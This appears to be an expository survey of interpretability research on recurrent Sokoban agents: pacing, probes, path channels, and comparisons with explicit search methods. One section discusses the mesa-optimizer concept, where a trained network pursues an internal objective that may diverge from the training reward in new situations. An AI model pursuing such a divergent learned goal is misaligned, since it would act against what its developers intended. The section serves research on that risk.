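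Waiting longer does not always help. The solve rate peaked at six extra steps and was slightly lower by 16. The DRC solved one puzzle from outside the training set with 0 to 16 extra steps but failed with 32 or more. During training, the board usually changes from one step to the next, so a long wait may let the activations drift into patterns that the network never learned to use. MuZero's scores in several games also fell when it searched for much longer than in training. Some errors do not seem to be caused by a lack of time. In one level, the DRC keeps pushing two boxes onto the same target in turn, removing one to make room for the other, until the episode ends.

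### Walking in circles

The agent can also gain time to think on its own. It sometimes walks in a small loop and returns to where it started without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues call this pacing and recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, after merging overlapping ones.

Pacing has a price. Besides the penalty of 0.1 per step, it delays every later reward, and their training multiplied rewards by 0.97 for each step of delay. Suppose the agent can expect a discounted return of 5 if it starts pushing now. A cycle of two steps costs about 0.2 in penalties and reduces the value of whatever follows by 6%, so it is worthwhile only if the expected return afterwards is above

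(5 + 0.197) / 0.97² ≈ 5.5.

If two more steps of computation often prevent a fatal push, the cycle can gain the agent more reward than it loses. Reinforcement learning could then produce the habit without any signal that more time is needed. Episodes that happened to begin with some wandering would end better than expected, and the update would make wandering more likely in similar positions.

The timing of the cycles fits this account. Most begin within the first five steps of a level, when the plan is least developed and the most boxes are still at risk. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of these early cycles.

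Taufeeque and colleagues then measured the network's plan before and during cycles, using a linear probe to predict future box moves. They scored the predictions by F1, which is high only if most predicted moves happen and most actual moves were predicted. Because plans change during a level, they compared each step of a cycle with a step at the same point in another episode in which the agent was not pacing. The figures are for hard levels.

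| | Pacing | Not pacing |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of the plan at the first step | 51.1% | 68.1% |
| Improvement in F1 per step | 0.96 points | 0.60 points |
| Growth of the plan per step | 2.03 squares | 1.37 squares |

The agent tends to pace when its plan is poor, and the plan then improves faster than usual. Pacing may not be the cause, because a poor plan has more room to improve. The comparison matched steps by timing but not by plan quality, so it doesn't show whether the plan would have improved just as fast without the pacing.

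In a more direct test, the researchers held the agent still for N steps whenever it was about to begin a cycle of N steps. Waiting should be a substitute if the agent cycles to gain time, but not if it cycles to get somewhere or see something. In at least 60% of cases, the agent followed exactly the same path as after a real cycle for at least 30 steps, the median solution length on the training levels. Waiting also removed most of the need to cycle. In the N steps that followed, 82.4% of the agents did not start another cycle, compared with 98.8% after a real one.

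The original agent had no action for standing still, so it could delay only by moving in a loop. In the last experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues trained new agents that could wait. They kept the penalty for moving at 0.1 and set the penalty for waiting at 0.1, 0.09, 0.07 or 0.05. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more the agents waited. But the total number of steps they spent waiting and pacing stayed about the same or fell slightly, so waiting had mostly replaced walking in circles. This is what we would expect if the agents needed a certain amount of time and took it in whichever way carried the smallest penalty. These agents trained for 800 million steps and solved between 60% and 70% of medium levels.

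### Cycles that serve no purpose

Some of the cycles are probably accidents. About a quarter of the early cycles still occurred after a six-step wait, and nearly a fifth of agents paced again soon after a replaced cycle. Those agents may have needed more time, but in some cycles the plan improved no faster than usual.

A simple test level with one box and two equally good ways to reach it shows how an accidental cycle can arise. The agent takes three steps to the right, goes back to the start and then takes the left-hand route. The level doesn't require long thought, so the detour looks more like a switch between two equal plans than a way to gain time to think. When the researchers edited the activations to favor one route from the first step, the agent followed it without turning back. The agent also walks in circles until time runs out once it has made a level unsolvable, so the researchers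 excluded all cycles after the last box to reach a target from the experiment with a lower penalty for waiting.

Insufficient training could also cause the pacing, since a fully trained agent might have stopped doing it. But the ResNet almost never paced, though it had the same amount of training and played worse. The comparison is imperfect because a network without memory makes the same calculation whenever it returns to the same position, so it would tend to repeat the loop forever. Training therefore creates much stronger pressure to remove cycles from a ResNet than from a DRC. In DRC(1,1), extra time removed only about 60% of early cycles, so a larger share of them may be accidental.

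The network does not seem to represent whether it is pacing. A probe for this reached an F1 of only 31%, compared with 12.8% for always answering "yes". Pacing can still be useful without such a representation.

### Thinking on the move

The agent's plan improves during ordinary steps as well as during cycles. A long walk to the next box gives the network time to compute without extra steps, and this affects how much computation it needs within each move. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, compared DRC-like agents that kept their memory between moves with similar agents that did not. Each agent went through its layers once per move, and all had about the same amount of computation, which could be used for more layers or wider ones.

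With the smallest budget, the best agent with memory had four layers and scored higher than the best agent without memory, which had eight. With the largest budget, agents without memory were still improving at 16 layers, while those with memory gained little beyond two to four. A probe for the agent's future movements suggests why two to four layers are enough. At the start of a level, a four-layer agent had a more complete plan than a two-layer one, but the two-layer agent caught up over the next few moves, and both played almost equally well. The two-layer agent's less complete starting plan would be most of a disadvantage in levels where the first push matters.

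Another option is to let the network control how long it computes before each move. In *Looped Actor*, Rusch, Seyde and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer policy that applies the same block up to 16 times and stops when another round hardly changes its move probabilities. In Boxoban levels that it solved, the average number of rounds rose from about 6 with one push remaining to more than 10 with 19 remaining. In levels that it failed, the number of rounds had no clear relation to the pushes remaining. The extra rounds mostly improved the early part of the plan. Between the first round and the sixteenth, a probe's accuracy at identifying the next push of an optimal solution rose from 50% to 75%, but its accuracy for the sixteenth push rose only from 27% to 30%.

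Versions fixed at four or eight rounds solved far fewer levels. A version fixed at 16 did as well as the flexible version, but the flexible version ran more than 60% faster because it usually stopped early. The flexible version also clearly beat DRC(3,3), but Rusch and colleagues had removed the DRC's memory between moves so that both networks planned from the current board alone. The DRC could therefore not continue a plan from one move to the next, so the result does not show which design is better when the DRC keeps its memory.

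## The plan inside the Sokoban agent

The DRC solves more levels after waiting. The board does not change while it waits, so the improvement must come from a change in its memory. Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. each applied linear probes to the memory of their own DRC(3,3) and found that it encodes the agent's future moves square by square.

### Arrows on the board

Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan in Sokoban would consist of facts about single squares, because a DRC keeps a separate memory for every square. They picked two:

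- *agent approach direction*: whether the agent will step onto this square again and, if so, from which side;
- *box push direction*: whether the agent will push a box off this square again and, if so, which way the next one will go.

Each question has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. The correct answer depends on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill in the labels only after an episode had ended. The labels also change during an episode. Once the last box has left a square, the push direction for that square becomes "never".

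The smallest probes read only the 32 numbers that one layer's memory holds for a square, while larger ones also read the eight surrounding squares. Bush and colleagues gave the comparison probes the same squares of the raw board. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would be right most of the time. The researchers therefore used macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five answers.

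The memory probes scored far higher than the board probes. Adding the surrounding squares improved the board probes a lot but barely improved the memory probes. A probe that had to compute the moves would need to include the neighboring squares, so the small gain for the memory probes suggests that the answer was already stored in memory at each square. The scores were similar in all three layers.

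When the researchers drew the decoded answers as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets, and they often showed a complete solution within the first few steps. The agent's path had more mistakes than the boxes' routes, usually in the walks between pushes. Bush and colleagues suspect the network plans the boxes' routes first and then adds the walking.

### Fifteen extra ticks

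To see how a plan forms, Bush and colleagues held the agent still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes and decoded the arrows after each of the 15 ticks. The F1 scores, which measure how well the arrows predict what the agent later does, rose over this period for both kinds of arrow in every layer. The network was therefore settling on a course of action, though not necessarily a good one, since an agent that had settled on a route that could not solve the puzzle would score just as well.

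Blocked-corridor levels are more informative because the agent can solve them only with a better plan, one that doesn't push the near box straight onto its target. Bush and colleagues built versions with corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares. To solve at least half the levels at each length, the agent needed 0, 1, 2 and 3 thinking steps respectively, or one more step (three ticks) for every four extra squares.

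The arrows show why. In the longest corridors, they at first lead the agent straight into the tempting push. A path then grows backward from the far box, a few squares at a time. When the path reaches the entrance, the arrows around the near box change so that the agent pushes that box out of the way. The length of the corridor should not have mattered if the network just needed a moment to settle.

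Arrows also changed on other handcrafted boards. In one level, two boxes had arrows to the same target for the first three ticks. Only one of the boxes could reach any other target, and its arrows switched to another target over the next two ticks. Paths grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, and sometimes several grew in a single tick. Paths even formed on boards from which the researchers had removed the agent, though some later faded.

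Bush and colleagues concluded that the network had learned something like a parallel bidirectional search, which starts from both ends of a problem and stops when the two halves meet. With three options per move and a solution ten moves long, a search from one end may have to follow 3^10 = 59,049 sequences, while two searches of five moves each follow 2 × 3^5 = 486. The researchers designed the example boards to make such patterns easy to see and chose which examples to present, so the examples do not show how often the network works this way.

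### Sending the agent the long way round

The probes also supply a way to change the plan. For each answer k, a probe has a list of 32 weights, w_k. Adding this list to a square's memory g,

g′ = g + w_k,

raises the probe's score for that answer at that square.

Bush and colleagues made two sets of 200 levels, each with a short route and a long one. In the first set, the agent has to walk to the part of the board that contains the boxes. In the second, three boxes are next to targets and the fourth must be pushed further. Without interference, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the "never" weights to the squares of the short route at every step, and added the weights for one direction at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they used random weights of similar size.

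| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe weights | Agent's route: random weights | Box's route: probe weights | Box's route: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights did surprisingly well on the agent's route, but the results varied widely between random sets, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 points. Perhaps any strong disturbance along the short route can push the agent off it. The contrast with random weights is clearest for the box's route in layer 3, where they almost never worked.

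Those edits made the agent play worse, but Bush and colleagues also used single arrows to make it play better. They tested 200 blocked-corridor levels, none of which the agent could solve without waiting. They either marked the corridor entrance as a square the agent would step onto, or marked the near box to be pushed out of the way. Both edits let the agent solve levels without waiting, which is good evidence that thinking time helps by putting such arrows in place. In layer 2, the entrance arrow worked very well, but the box arrow worked no better than random weights. In layer 3, the box arrow was much more effective than the entrance arrow. Bush and colleagues infer that the network detects conflicts between planned paths in layer 2 or on the way to layer 3, and reroutes boxes in layer 3.

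They also saved a copy of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each copy, they measured the probe scores and counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels it solved with five thinking steps than without them. The probe scores correlated strongly with the number of extra levels solved, and the thinking steps helped reliably only once the arrows in the agent's last layer were fairly accurate. Many things improve together early in training, so this correlation would be weak evidence without the edits.

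### Single pushes on hard levels

Bush and colleagues' edits changed a single decision on boards built around it. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change arbitrary pushes on the hard Boxoban levels. Their probe for box directions reads all three layers at once and reached an F1 of 86.4%. It could predict box moves 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

They used a more careful edit, which makes the smallest change to the activations h that brings the score for the desired direction up to a chosen level α:

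h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − p·h)

Here p is the probe's list of weights for that direction. With α = 30 and a current score of 12, the edit raises the score by 18. If the score is already above 30, the edit leaves it unchanged. The researchers also set the scores of the other four answers to zero.

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
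| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent's moves | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The average counts every attempt separately. The best case tries all three alternative directions for a move and counts a success if any of them works. Taufeeque and colleagues introduced the best case because the agent seemed to resist edits that would get a box stuck against a wall. It may well resist them, but allowing three attempts also raises the success rate. Three independent attempts that each worked 49.3% of the time would succeed at least once in 87% of cases, so the higher figure is not enough by itself to show that the failures came from bad pushes.

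In the third row, a probe could predict fairly well from the network's activations which box the agent would push next, but editing that information rarely changed the agent's behavior.

Edits to the agent's own path worked over 90% of the time for Bush and colleagues but 7% of the time for Taufeeque and colleagues, whose tests were different. Bush and colleagues blocked a whole route on boards where the agent's walk was the only real choice. Taufeeque and colleagues edited single squares on hard levels, where the boxes' routes largely dictate where the agent must go, and these edits left those routes intact. They also saw box routes direct the agent on a nearly empty board, where it followed an edited box route for as long as the edits continued, then switched to a shorter one.

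A network can form this kind of plan without memory. A probe on all layers of the ResNet, which has none, predicted box directions with an F1 of 84.5% on medium levels. Predictions improved through the ResNet's early and middle layers, but it computes its plan afresh at every move, so the plan does not improve from one move to the next as the DRC's does.

### Path channels

A probe can locate a plan without explaining how the network made it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, looked for the mechanism in the weights of the 2024 network. (The ICLR conference published the work in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.)

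Each of the network's three layers has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand.

| Group | Channels | What activates them |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | a box will leave the square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | the agent will leave the square in the channel's direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | movements in several directions |
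| Next action | 8 | the agent's next move |
| Objects | 8 | mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent |
| Unlabeled | 21 | unclear |

The 59 channels in the first three groups are the *path channels*. A planned route is a chain of squares, each active in the channel for the direction of the next square. The earlier probes added up these channels.

The network has several channels for each direction, partly because two boxes may cross the same square at different times. Suppose one box will soon leave a square to the right, and another will later leave it downward. Short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and while the "right" channel is active, it keeps the short-term "down" channel off. A long-term channel, which covers moves about 10 to 50 steps away, stores the later push. Once the first box has left, the "right" channel turns off and the stored push moves into the short-term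 "down" channel.

### How paths grow and die back

The network builds these chains with its convolution kernels, the small grids of weights through which a channel affects itself and the other channels at the next update. The kernels that take the board as input start short pieces of path at the boxes, the agent and the squares leading to the targets. Other kernels then lengthen the pieces. In a "right" channel, for example, one kernel copies activation to the next square on the right, extending a path forward from a box, and another copies it to the left, extending a path backward from a target.

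Turning kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's. Their weights are smaller than the straight kernels' weights, so paths turn mostly where they cannot go straight. Walls and targets add negative amounts that stop paths from growing through them. Together, these kernels encode some of the rules of Sokoban, such as that a pushed box moves one square in the direction of the push. Taufeeque and colleagues call them a transition model, the part of a world model that predicts the next state.

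The network also has to remove paths that have already grown into dead ends. In one case on a 20×20 board, a path growing backward from the target reached a junction and continued straight up, because the straight kernels are stronger. It hit a wall, turned right and hit another. The activation at the second wall became negative, and the kernels that had extended the path spread the negative value back along it. This weakened the path at the junction, so the other branch could grow until it met the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced the activations at the wall to be positive, the dead-end path survived and the network's plan went through the wall.

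They then searched 512 levels for similar events, in which a square in a plan lost more than half its activation just after a neighboring square had turned negative. Forcing the neighbor to be positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. The short-term figure is lower, probably because those channels also turn negative when directions compete.

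### One box, two routes

On the board below, the agent can push the box down twice and then right three times, or right three times and then down twice. Both solutions take eight moves.

```
#######
#@    #
# $   #
#  ## #
#    .#
#######
```

The kernels start a "down" path and a "right" path at the box. They also mark the square above the target with "down" and the square to its left with "right". The "down" path grows to the bottom row, turns and joins the path leading into the target from the left. The "right" path grows along the box's row to the last column, turns and joins the path leading into the target from above. The box's square is now active in two channels, but the agent can push the box only one way.

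The short-term channels settle this by suppressing one another. At each square, every direction strengthens itself and weakens the others. A simple version of the rule, with invented numbers, is

new down = 1.5 × down − 0.5 × right,

and the same with the directions exchanged, with results limited to between 0 and 1. Suppose "down" starts very slightly ahead.

| Round | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|
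| 0 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The gap between the two directions doubles each round until only one is left. In the trained network, "down" strengthens itself slightly more than "right", which is enough to break a tie. Taufeeque and colleagues tested a level with two equal routes of this shape. The network settled the direction at the box by the end of its second step, while the paths were still growing in the third. When they set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

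### Testing the explanation

If the path channels store the plan, erasing their memory should lower the solve rate more than erasing that of the other channels. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by replacing a group's activations with those the network would have had if it had started with an empty memory one step earlier. This removes older information but keeps whatever the channels can compute in a single step. On medium levels, doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels. The other channels therefore matter less but still contribute, and the unlabeled ones seem to be used on harder levels.

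They also edited channels directly at 10,000 moments in play to change the agent's next action.

| Channels edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next action, spread over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement | 88.1% |
| Box movement only | 86.3% |
| Agent movement only | 53.2% |

The first two figures are unsurprising because these channels are the last stage before the output. The 86.3% for box movement is only slightly better than the 2024 probe's best-case 82.5%. The best case is the fairer comparison because any alternative action counted in both tests. The agent-movement channels scored lower because they affect the action only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

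Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same kinds of channels and extension kernels. An automatic method found between 28 and 36 movement channels in each. Most also had clear competition between directions. In the original network, this competition was in place after 19 million of the two billion training steps, within the period when Bush and colleagues saw readable plans emerge in their own network. The mechanism therefore seems to be a stable result of training a DRC(3,3) on Sokoban, but a transformer or a ResNet might learn a different one.

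Parts of the agent's behavior remain unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first. This saves walking, but the mechanism described above does not explain when the agent switches. Moving the agent's starting position by one square can also change which route it chooses, even when the move does not affect which route is better.

### Does the network search?

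Under the 2024 definition, search means generating plans, evaluating them and selecting the one with the highest value. The network clearly does the first of these. Two routes for the same box can be active at once, as in the two-route level.

Whether the network evaluates its plans is harder to establish. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes to predict the network's own value estimate. A probe using the whole board could explain at least 97.7% of the variation in that estimate. Probes using single squares explained between 41.0% and 79.2%, and their predictions did not appear to show the values of different plans. This was part of the group's case against search. But the value estimate covers the whole level and can largely be worked out by counting the squares the agent will step on. The probes therefore tested for a forecast of total reward for each plan, and a network could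 compare routes by some cruder measure.

The 2025 analysis found a cruder measure in the network, the strength of a path's activations. This strength carries some information about outcomes, because a dead end weakens the activations along the whole path leading to it and changes which route the network keeps. In this way, the network evaluates whether a route works. Giving it two working routes can test whether it also evaluates how good each one is.

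On a level with routes of 7 and 13 squares, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote both paths into the network's memory, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer path, which reached the target with a stronger activation. When the longer path was three squares short and the shorter one two, the network chose the shorter one. A path's activation strength therefore does not measure its length. The agent still usually takes short routes, because a short path that starts from nothing tends to reach the target first.

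If "value" just means activation strength, the claim that the network selects the path with the "highest value" is circular, because the strongest path has the highest value by definition. The dead-end experiments give the claim some content by showing that strength depends on whether a path is feasible. They do not show that the network ranks working routes by the reward they would bring, and the test with two routes suggests that it does not.

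Bush and colleagues describe a parallel bidirectional search, which fits the kernels well because they extend paths from both ends at once. This also helps explain why the thinking time a level needs was barely related to the number of positions A* examines. A* examines positions one at a time, while a network that extends all its paths together needs time mainly for the longest one.

In a standard Sokoban search, each node is a complete arrangement of the agent and all the boxes. The DRC instead extends a route for each box separately, so it must resolve conflicts between boxes as they appear. This may be why it sometimes pushes two boxes onto the same target in turn until time runs out. Taufeeque and colleagues compare this failure to Sussman's anomaly, a classic problem in which a planner that handles its goals one at a time keeps undoing one to achieve another.

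The DRC plans by the criteria of Bush and colleagues, because it forms routes, drops those that lead nowhere and acts on the rest. It also meets the 2024 definition of search if competing path segments count as partial plans and feasibility counts as value. There is no good evidence that it compares complete solutions by expected reward, as MuZero's search does with complete or partial lines of play.

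### The mesa-optimizer claim

The answer matters for a debate about the goals of trained networks. Training optimizes a network's weights to earn more reward. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) considered what happens if the resulting network is an optimizer too. Such a network, which they called a *mesa-optimizer*, would search through possible plans or outputs for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. That objective could lead to the same behavior as the training reward on every training level but to different behavior elsewhere.

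In a 2024 post, Taufeeque and colleagues presented the DRC as the first clear-cut example of a mesa-optimizer that researchers could study. Their paper on the same network concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search, which would mean it is not a mesa-optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. The 2025 paper makes a stronger case, claiming to settle whether mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. It cites the planning mechanism and path strength, which it describes as a learned value function. It also notes that path strength ignores path length, whereas the training reward penalized every step.

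One objection is that the network has no separate objective. In AlphaZero, a programmer could replace the value network with one that scores losing positions highly, and the same search would favor losing moves. In the DRC, the goal of getting boxes to targets is built into the kernels that start, extend and stop the paths, and the same activations serve as both the plan and its score. Whether this counts as a represented objective depends on how strictly one reads the definition.

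The DRC's goal is also very narrow. *A Recurrent CNN Finds Maze Paths by Filling Dead Ends*, a post about an earlier project that led to the Sokoban work, describes a network that can connect any two points in a maze. The post calls this network technically a learned optimizer, but of little use for studying more capable ones because it can pursue so few goals. The same is largely true of the DRC, which connects boxes to targets. It can still be an optimizer, as a chess engine is with its single goal, but we can learn less from it about networks that could pursue many goals.

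The network's indifference to path length could be a shortcut in pursuing the same goal rather than a sign of a different one, since the path that connects first is usually short. The clearest evidence for this indifference comes from a test in which the researchers wrote half-finished paths into the network's memory. Hubinger and colleagues warned of a network that competently pursues the wrong outcome in a new situation, and choosing a longer route to the right target is a much milder fault.

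## Sokoban agents that search, on the same levels

Guez and colleagues compared DRCs, which act directly from their policy, with explicit search, which uses the rules of Sokoban to try out pushes before making them. On their hardest levels, DRC(9,1) solved 80% in under 48 minutes. Levin tree search, guided by the policy of a one-layer DRC(1,1), solved 94% but took 10 hours.

On the 3,332 hard levels, the policy took less than a second per level on average and failed to solve about 670. The search took about 11 seconds per level and failed to solve about 200. The two programs used different networks, so the difference in results doesn't measure the effect of search alone. Running one network with and without search would be a cleaner test.

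The choice of levels also put trained policies at a disadvantage. Guez and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on easy and medium levels until it solved about 85% of them, then kept the levels from a separate medium set that it failed ten times in a row. A similar network, such as DRC(9,1), is most likely to fail on these levels. The search was also at a disadvantage, because its guide was a DRC(1,1), and a memoryless version of that network had already failed every medium level.

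### Levin tree search

*Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) presents Levin tree search, which is designed for problems with no opponent, where any sequence of moves that reaches the goal is a solution. MCTS is poorly suited to such problems if the only reward comes at the end, because it has no values to compare until it finds a solution.

Levin tree search keeps a list of positions that it has reached but not yet explored. Each has a cost:

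cost(n) = d(n) / π(n)

Here d(n) is the number of positions on the path from the start to n, counting both ends, and π(n) is the product of the policy's probabilities for the moves along that path. The program next explores the position with the lowest value under this formula, adds the positions one move beyond it to the list, and stops when it reaches a solved level. It skips a position if it has already reached the same arrangement of agent and boxes by a path at least as probable.

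Suppose the policy gives moving left a probability of 0.84 and moving right 0.16. Left leads into an endless corridor, and right leads to a position where the only move solves the level. The search explores the position with the lowest score first, where the score is the number of positions on the path, including the start, divided by the path's probability. The first corridor position scores 2 / 0.84 ≈ 2.4, and each one after that scores about 1.2 more. The position on the right scores 2 / 0.16 = 12.5, so the search explores nine corridor positions before trying it. The solution scores 3 / 0.16 = 18.75, so the search explores five more corridor positions before reaching it. Counting the start, the solution is the 17th position explored. A search that always took the most probable position would never leave the corridor, because every position there has a probability of 0.84.

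The number of positions explored, N, can never exceed the cost of the cheapest solution:

N ≤ min d(n) / π(n), taken over all solutions n.

In the example, the limit is 18. The limit holds because, if c is the lowest cost of any solution, every position the search explores up to finding that solution has a cost of at most c. A branch that ends at position n therefore contains at most c · π(n) positions. The probabilities of the branches add up to at most 1, because the moves from each position divide its probability among them, so all the branches together contain at most c positions.

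The limit depends heavily on the policy. For a 30-move solution, it is about 730 positions if every move has a probability of 0.9, and 33 billion if every move has a probability of 0.5. A single necessary push with a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.9 multiplies the limit by 900, and if that push has a probability of zero, the search never finds the solution. Orseau and colleagues therefore also tested a version that mixes 1% random choice into the policy.

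*Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) also gives a lower limit on the number of positions the search must explore. If every position offers two equally probable moves and the only solution is ten moves deep, the limit is 930. The tree has only 1,023 positions above that depth, so a search with an uninformative policy must explore almost all of them.

### Solving what the policy never solved

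Orseau and colleagues tested the search on 1,000 unfiltered Boxoban levels. A small convolutional network trained on 3.5 billion steps of play guided the search.

| Method | Levels solved | Positions explored |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, one attempt per level | 669 | 0.09 million |
| Policy, up to 200 attempts | 881 | 5.8 million |
| Levin tree search, all moves equally probable | 88 | 94 million |
| Levin tree search, trained policy | 1,000 | 6.6 million |
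| Levin tree search, trained policy with 1% random choice | 1,000 | 5.0 million |
| LAMA, a classical planner | 1,000 | 3.2 million |

The network solved only about 65% of levels during training, so it had never completed levels like the hardest third, but the search solved them. Letting the policy try 200 times explored nearly as many positions as the search but left 119 levels unsolved. The search with equal probabilities, limited to 100,000 positions per level, did far worse than either. In this test, finding solutions that the policy had missed required both a trained policy and a systematic search.

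Two levels accounted for more than half of the 6.6 million positions. On most levels, Levin tree search explored far fewer positions than LAMA, and its solutions averaged 40 moves against LAMA's 52. But LAMA needed no training and explored fewer positions over the whole set. Unlike a DRC, both programs had the exact rules and could work out a complete solution before making the first move.

### Feeding imagined futures to a policy

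*Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Weber, Racanière and colleagues, 2017) describes I2A, an agent whose policy is trained to use the results of looking ahead. In Levin tree search, by contrast, the network learns to act alone, and a hand-written rule then uses its probabilities. I2A has a learned world model that predicts the next image and reward. Before each move, it imagines one future for every available action by taking that action in the model and then following a small policy network, trained to imitate the full agent, for a few more steps. A recurrent network condenses each imagined future into a list of numbers, and the final policy receives all the lists together with features of the real board.

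I2A learns during training how to use its predictions. It may learn to ignore them, and it does not have to choose the action with the best predicted result. When it predicted five steps ahead, it solved 85% of levels after a billion training steps, compared with 70% for a model-free network with slightly more parameters.

This freedom helped when the model was poor. Weber and colleagues substituted a smaller model whose predictions contained missing and duplicated objects, and I2A did about as well as before. They also built a version that scored each action by its predicted rewards and final value. This version did no better than an ordinary model-free agent with the good model, and its performance collapsed with the poor one. I2A could learn which parts of the predictions were reliable, whereas the scoring rule treated all the predictions as accurate.

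I2A solved 87% of levels with about 1,400 model steps per level. MCTS, which had an exact simulator and a trained value network, needed about 25,000 steps per level to solve as many, and it solved 95% with 100,000.

I2A, which has a separate world model, handled added boxes worse than two DRC agents without one. After training with four boxes, I2A solved 87% of four-box levels but only 53% of seven-box levels, a drop of 34 percentage points. The same change lowered the success rate of DRC(3,3) by only 3.5 points and that of DRC(1,1) by 18.5. The architectures differ in many other ways, so the world model may not explain I2A's larger drop. Still, having one was neither necessary nor sufficient for good results on these unfamiliar levels.

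### Learning the parts of a tree search

Guez, Weber and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Search with MCTSnets*, kept the outline of MCTS but replaced its formulas with networks. An ordinary search stores visit counts and average values for each move. An MCTSnet stores a list of numbers, h, for each position, and training determines what those numbers mean. One network fills in h for a new position, another uses h to choose which move to follow, and a third updates the parent position from its child:

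h_parent ← h_parent + g · f

The network takes in the two positions' lists, the move and its reward, and outputs an update f and a gate g. The gate, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the update to add. After the last simulation, a fourth network turns the current position's list into move probabilities.

With 25 simulations per move, an MCTSnet solved 84% of levels. Ordinary MCTS with the same number solved about 30% with a trained value network and about 65% when it also had a trained policy. The version with only a value network needed about 20 times as many simulations to match the MCTSnet. Even an MCTSnet that chose its simulated moves at random performed reasonably well. Much of the improvement therefore came from what the MCTSnet stored and how it combined the results.

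MCTSnets learned by imitating 250,000 recorded games rather than from reward. The games came from an MCTS program that ran about 2,000 simulations per move and solved about 92% of its levels. MCTSnets also used the exact simulator. Their 84% solve rate therefore measures how well a network can compress a long search into a short one, and isn't directly comparable with the 99% that DRC(3,3) reached by trial and error.

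### Thinker

*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to choose what to imagine. The agent takes 19 imaginary steps before every real move. In each step, it picks an action to try in a learned world model and decides whether to continue from the resulting position or go back to the present one. It must go back after five imaginary moves. The agent also receives a summary of what it has tried so far, including how often it has tried each action and the average and best returns that followed.

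Only real moves earn reward, so the agent learns to imagine in ways that improve its later choices. An ordinary model-free algorithm trains the agent, treating the world model as part of the environment. Thinker falls between explicit and internal search because its programmers wrote the procedure for moving around the tree and summarizing the results, while the agent learned which branches to follow and how to choose between them.

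The table shows the percentage of unfiltered levels solved after 20 million and 50 million frames (real steps in the game).

| Agent | 20 million frames | 50 million frames |
|---|---|---|
| Thinker | 88% | 95% |
| DRC, results from 2019 | 80% | 93% |
| DRC, trained again for the Thinker study | 68% | 92% |
| ResNet | 14% | 45% |
| I2A | 21% | 43% |
| Dreamer-v3, which trains its policy inside a learned world model | 12% | 32% |
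| MuZero | 0% | 21% |

Thinker learned fastest per frame, but the frame count excludes most of its computation, since it took 950 million imaginary steps alongside 50 million real ones. Training took about seven days on two A100 graphics processors, compared with two days for the DRC. At the DRC's rate, it could train on about 175 million frames in a week, and its solve rate was still rising at 50 million. A simpler version of Thinker took three days and performed about as well.

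MuZero's 21% comes from Hamrick and colleagues and reflects an early stage of training, not a limit on what MuZero can do. By comparison, MuZero trained on 20 billion frames for Atari games. Its world model probably also contributed to the low score. Thinker did much worse when Chung, Anokhin and Krueger gave it a model like MuZero's, which does not learn to predict the board.

After training, Thinker still solved more levels with its imaginary steps than its underlying policy did alone. MCTS needed 1,280 simulations with the same learned model to match Thinker's 20 steps, though that comparison favors Thinker somewhat because the model had trained on Thinker's own games. MCTS returns to the start of its tree each time it adds a position, while Thinker tended to follow one plan for several moves and go back when it turned out badly, for example when a box got stuck. When the researchers replaced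 the imaginary actions with random ones, performance fell sharply.

### Where solve rates stand

The best agents in the 2019 study solved 99% of unfiltered levels and 95% of medium ones without search, within two billion training steps, so the hard levels are a better test of whether search still helps. The 94% result for Levin tree search suggests that search does help when it has the exact rules and about 12 times as much time.

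The other figures do not form a ranking because the agents' training data and evaluations differ. The original I2A trained on freshly generated levels, MCTSnets on recorded games from 250,000 levels, and the DRC and Thinker on a fixed set of 900,000. Thinker's figures are averages over recent training games, while the DRC's 2019 figures come from separate test levels. The difference between training and test levels matters less here because 50 million frames are enough for only about one attempt at each training level.

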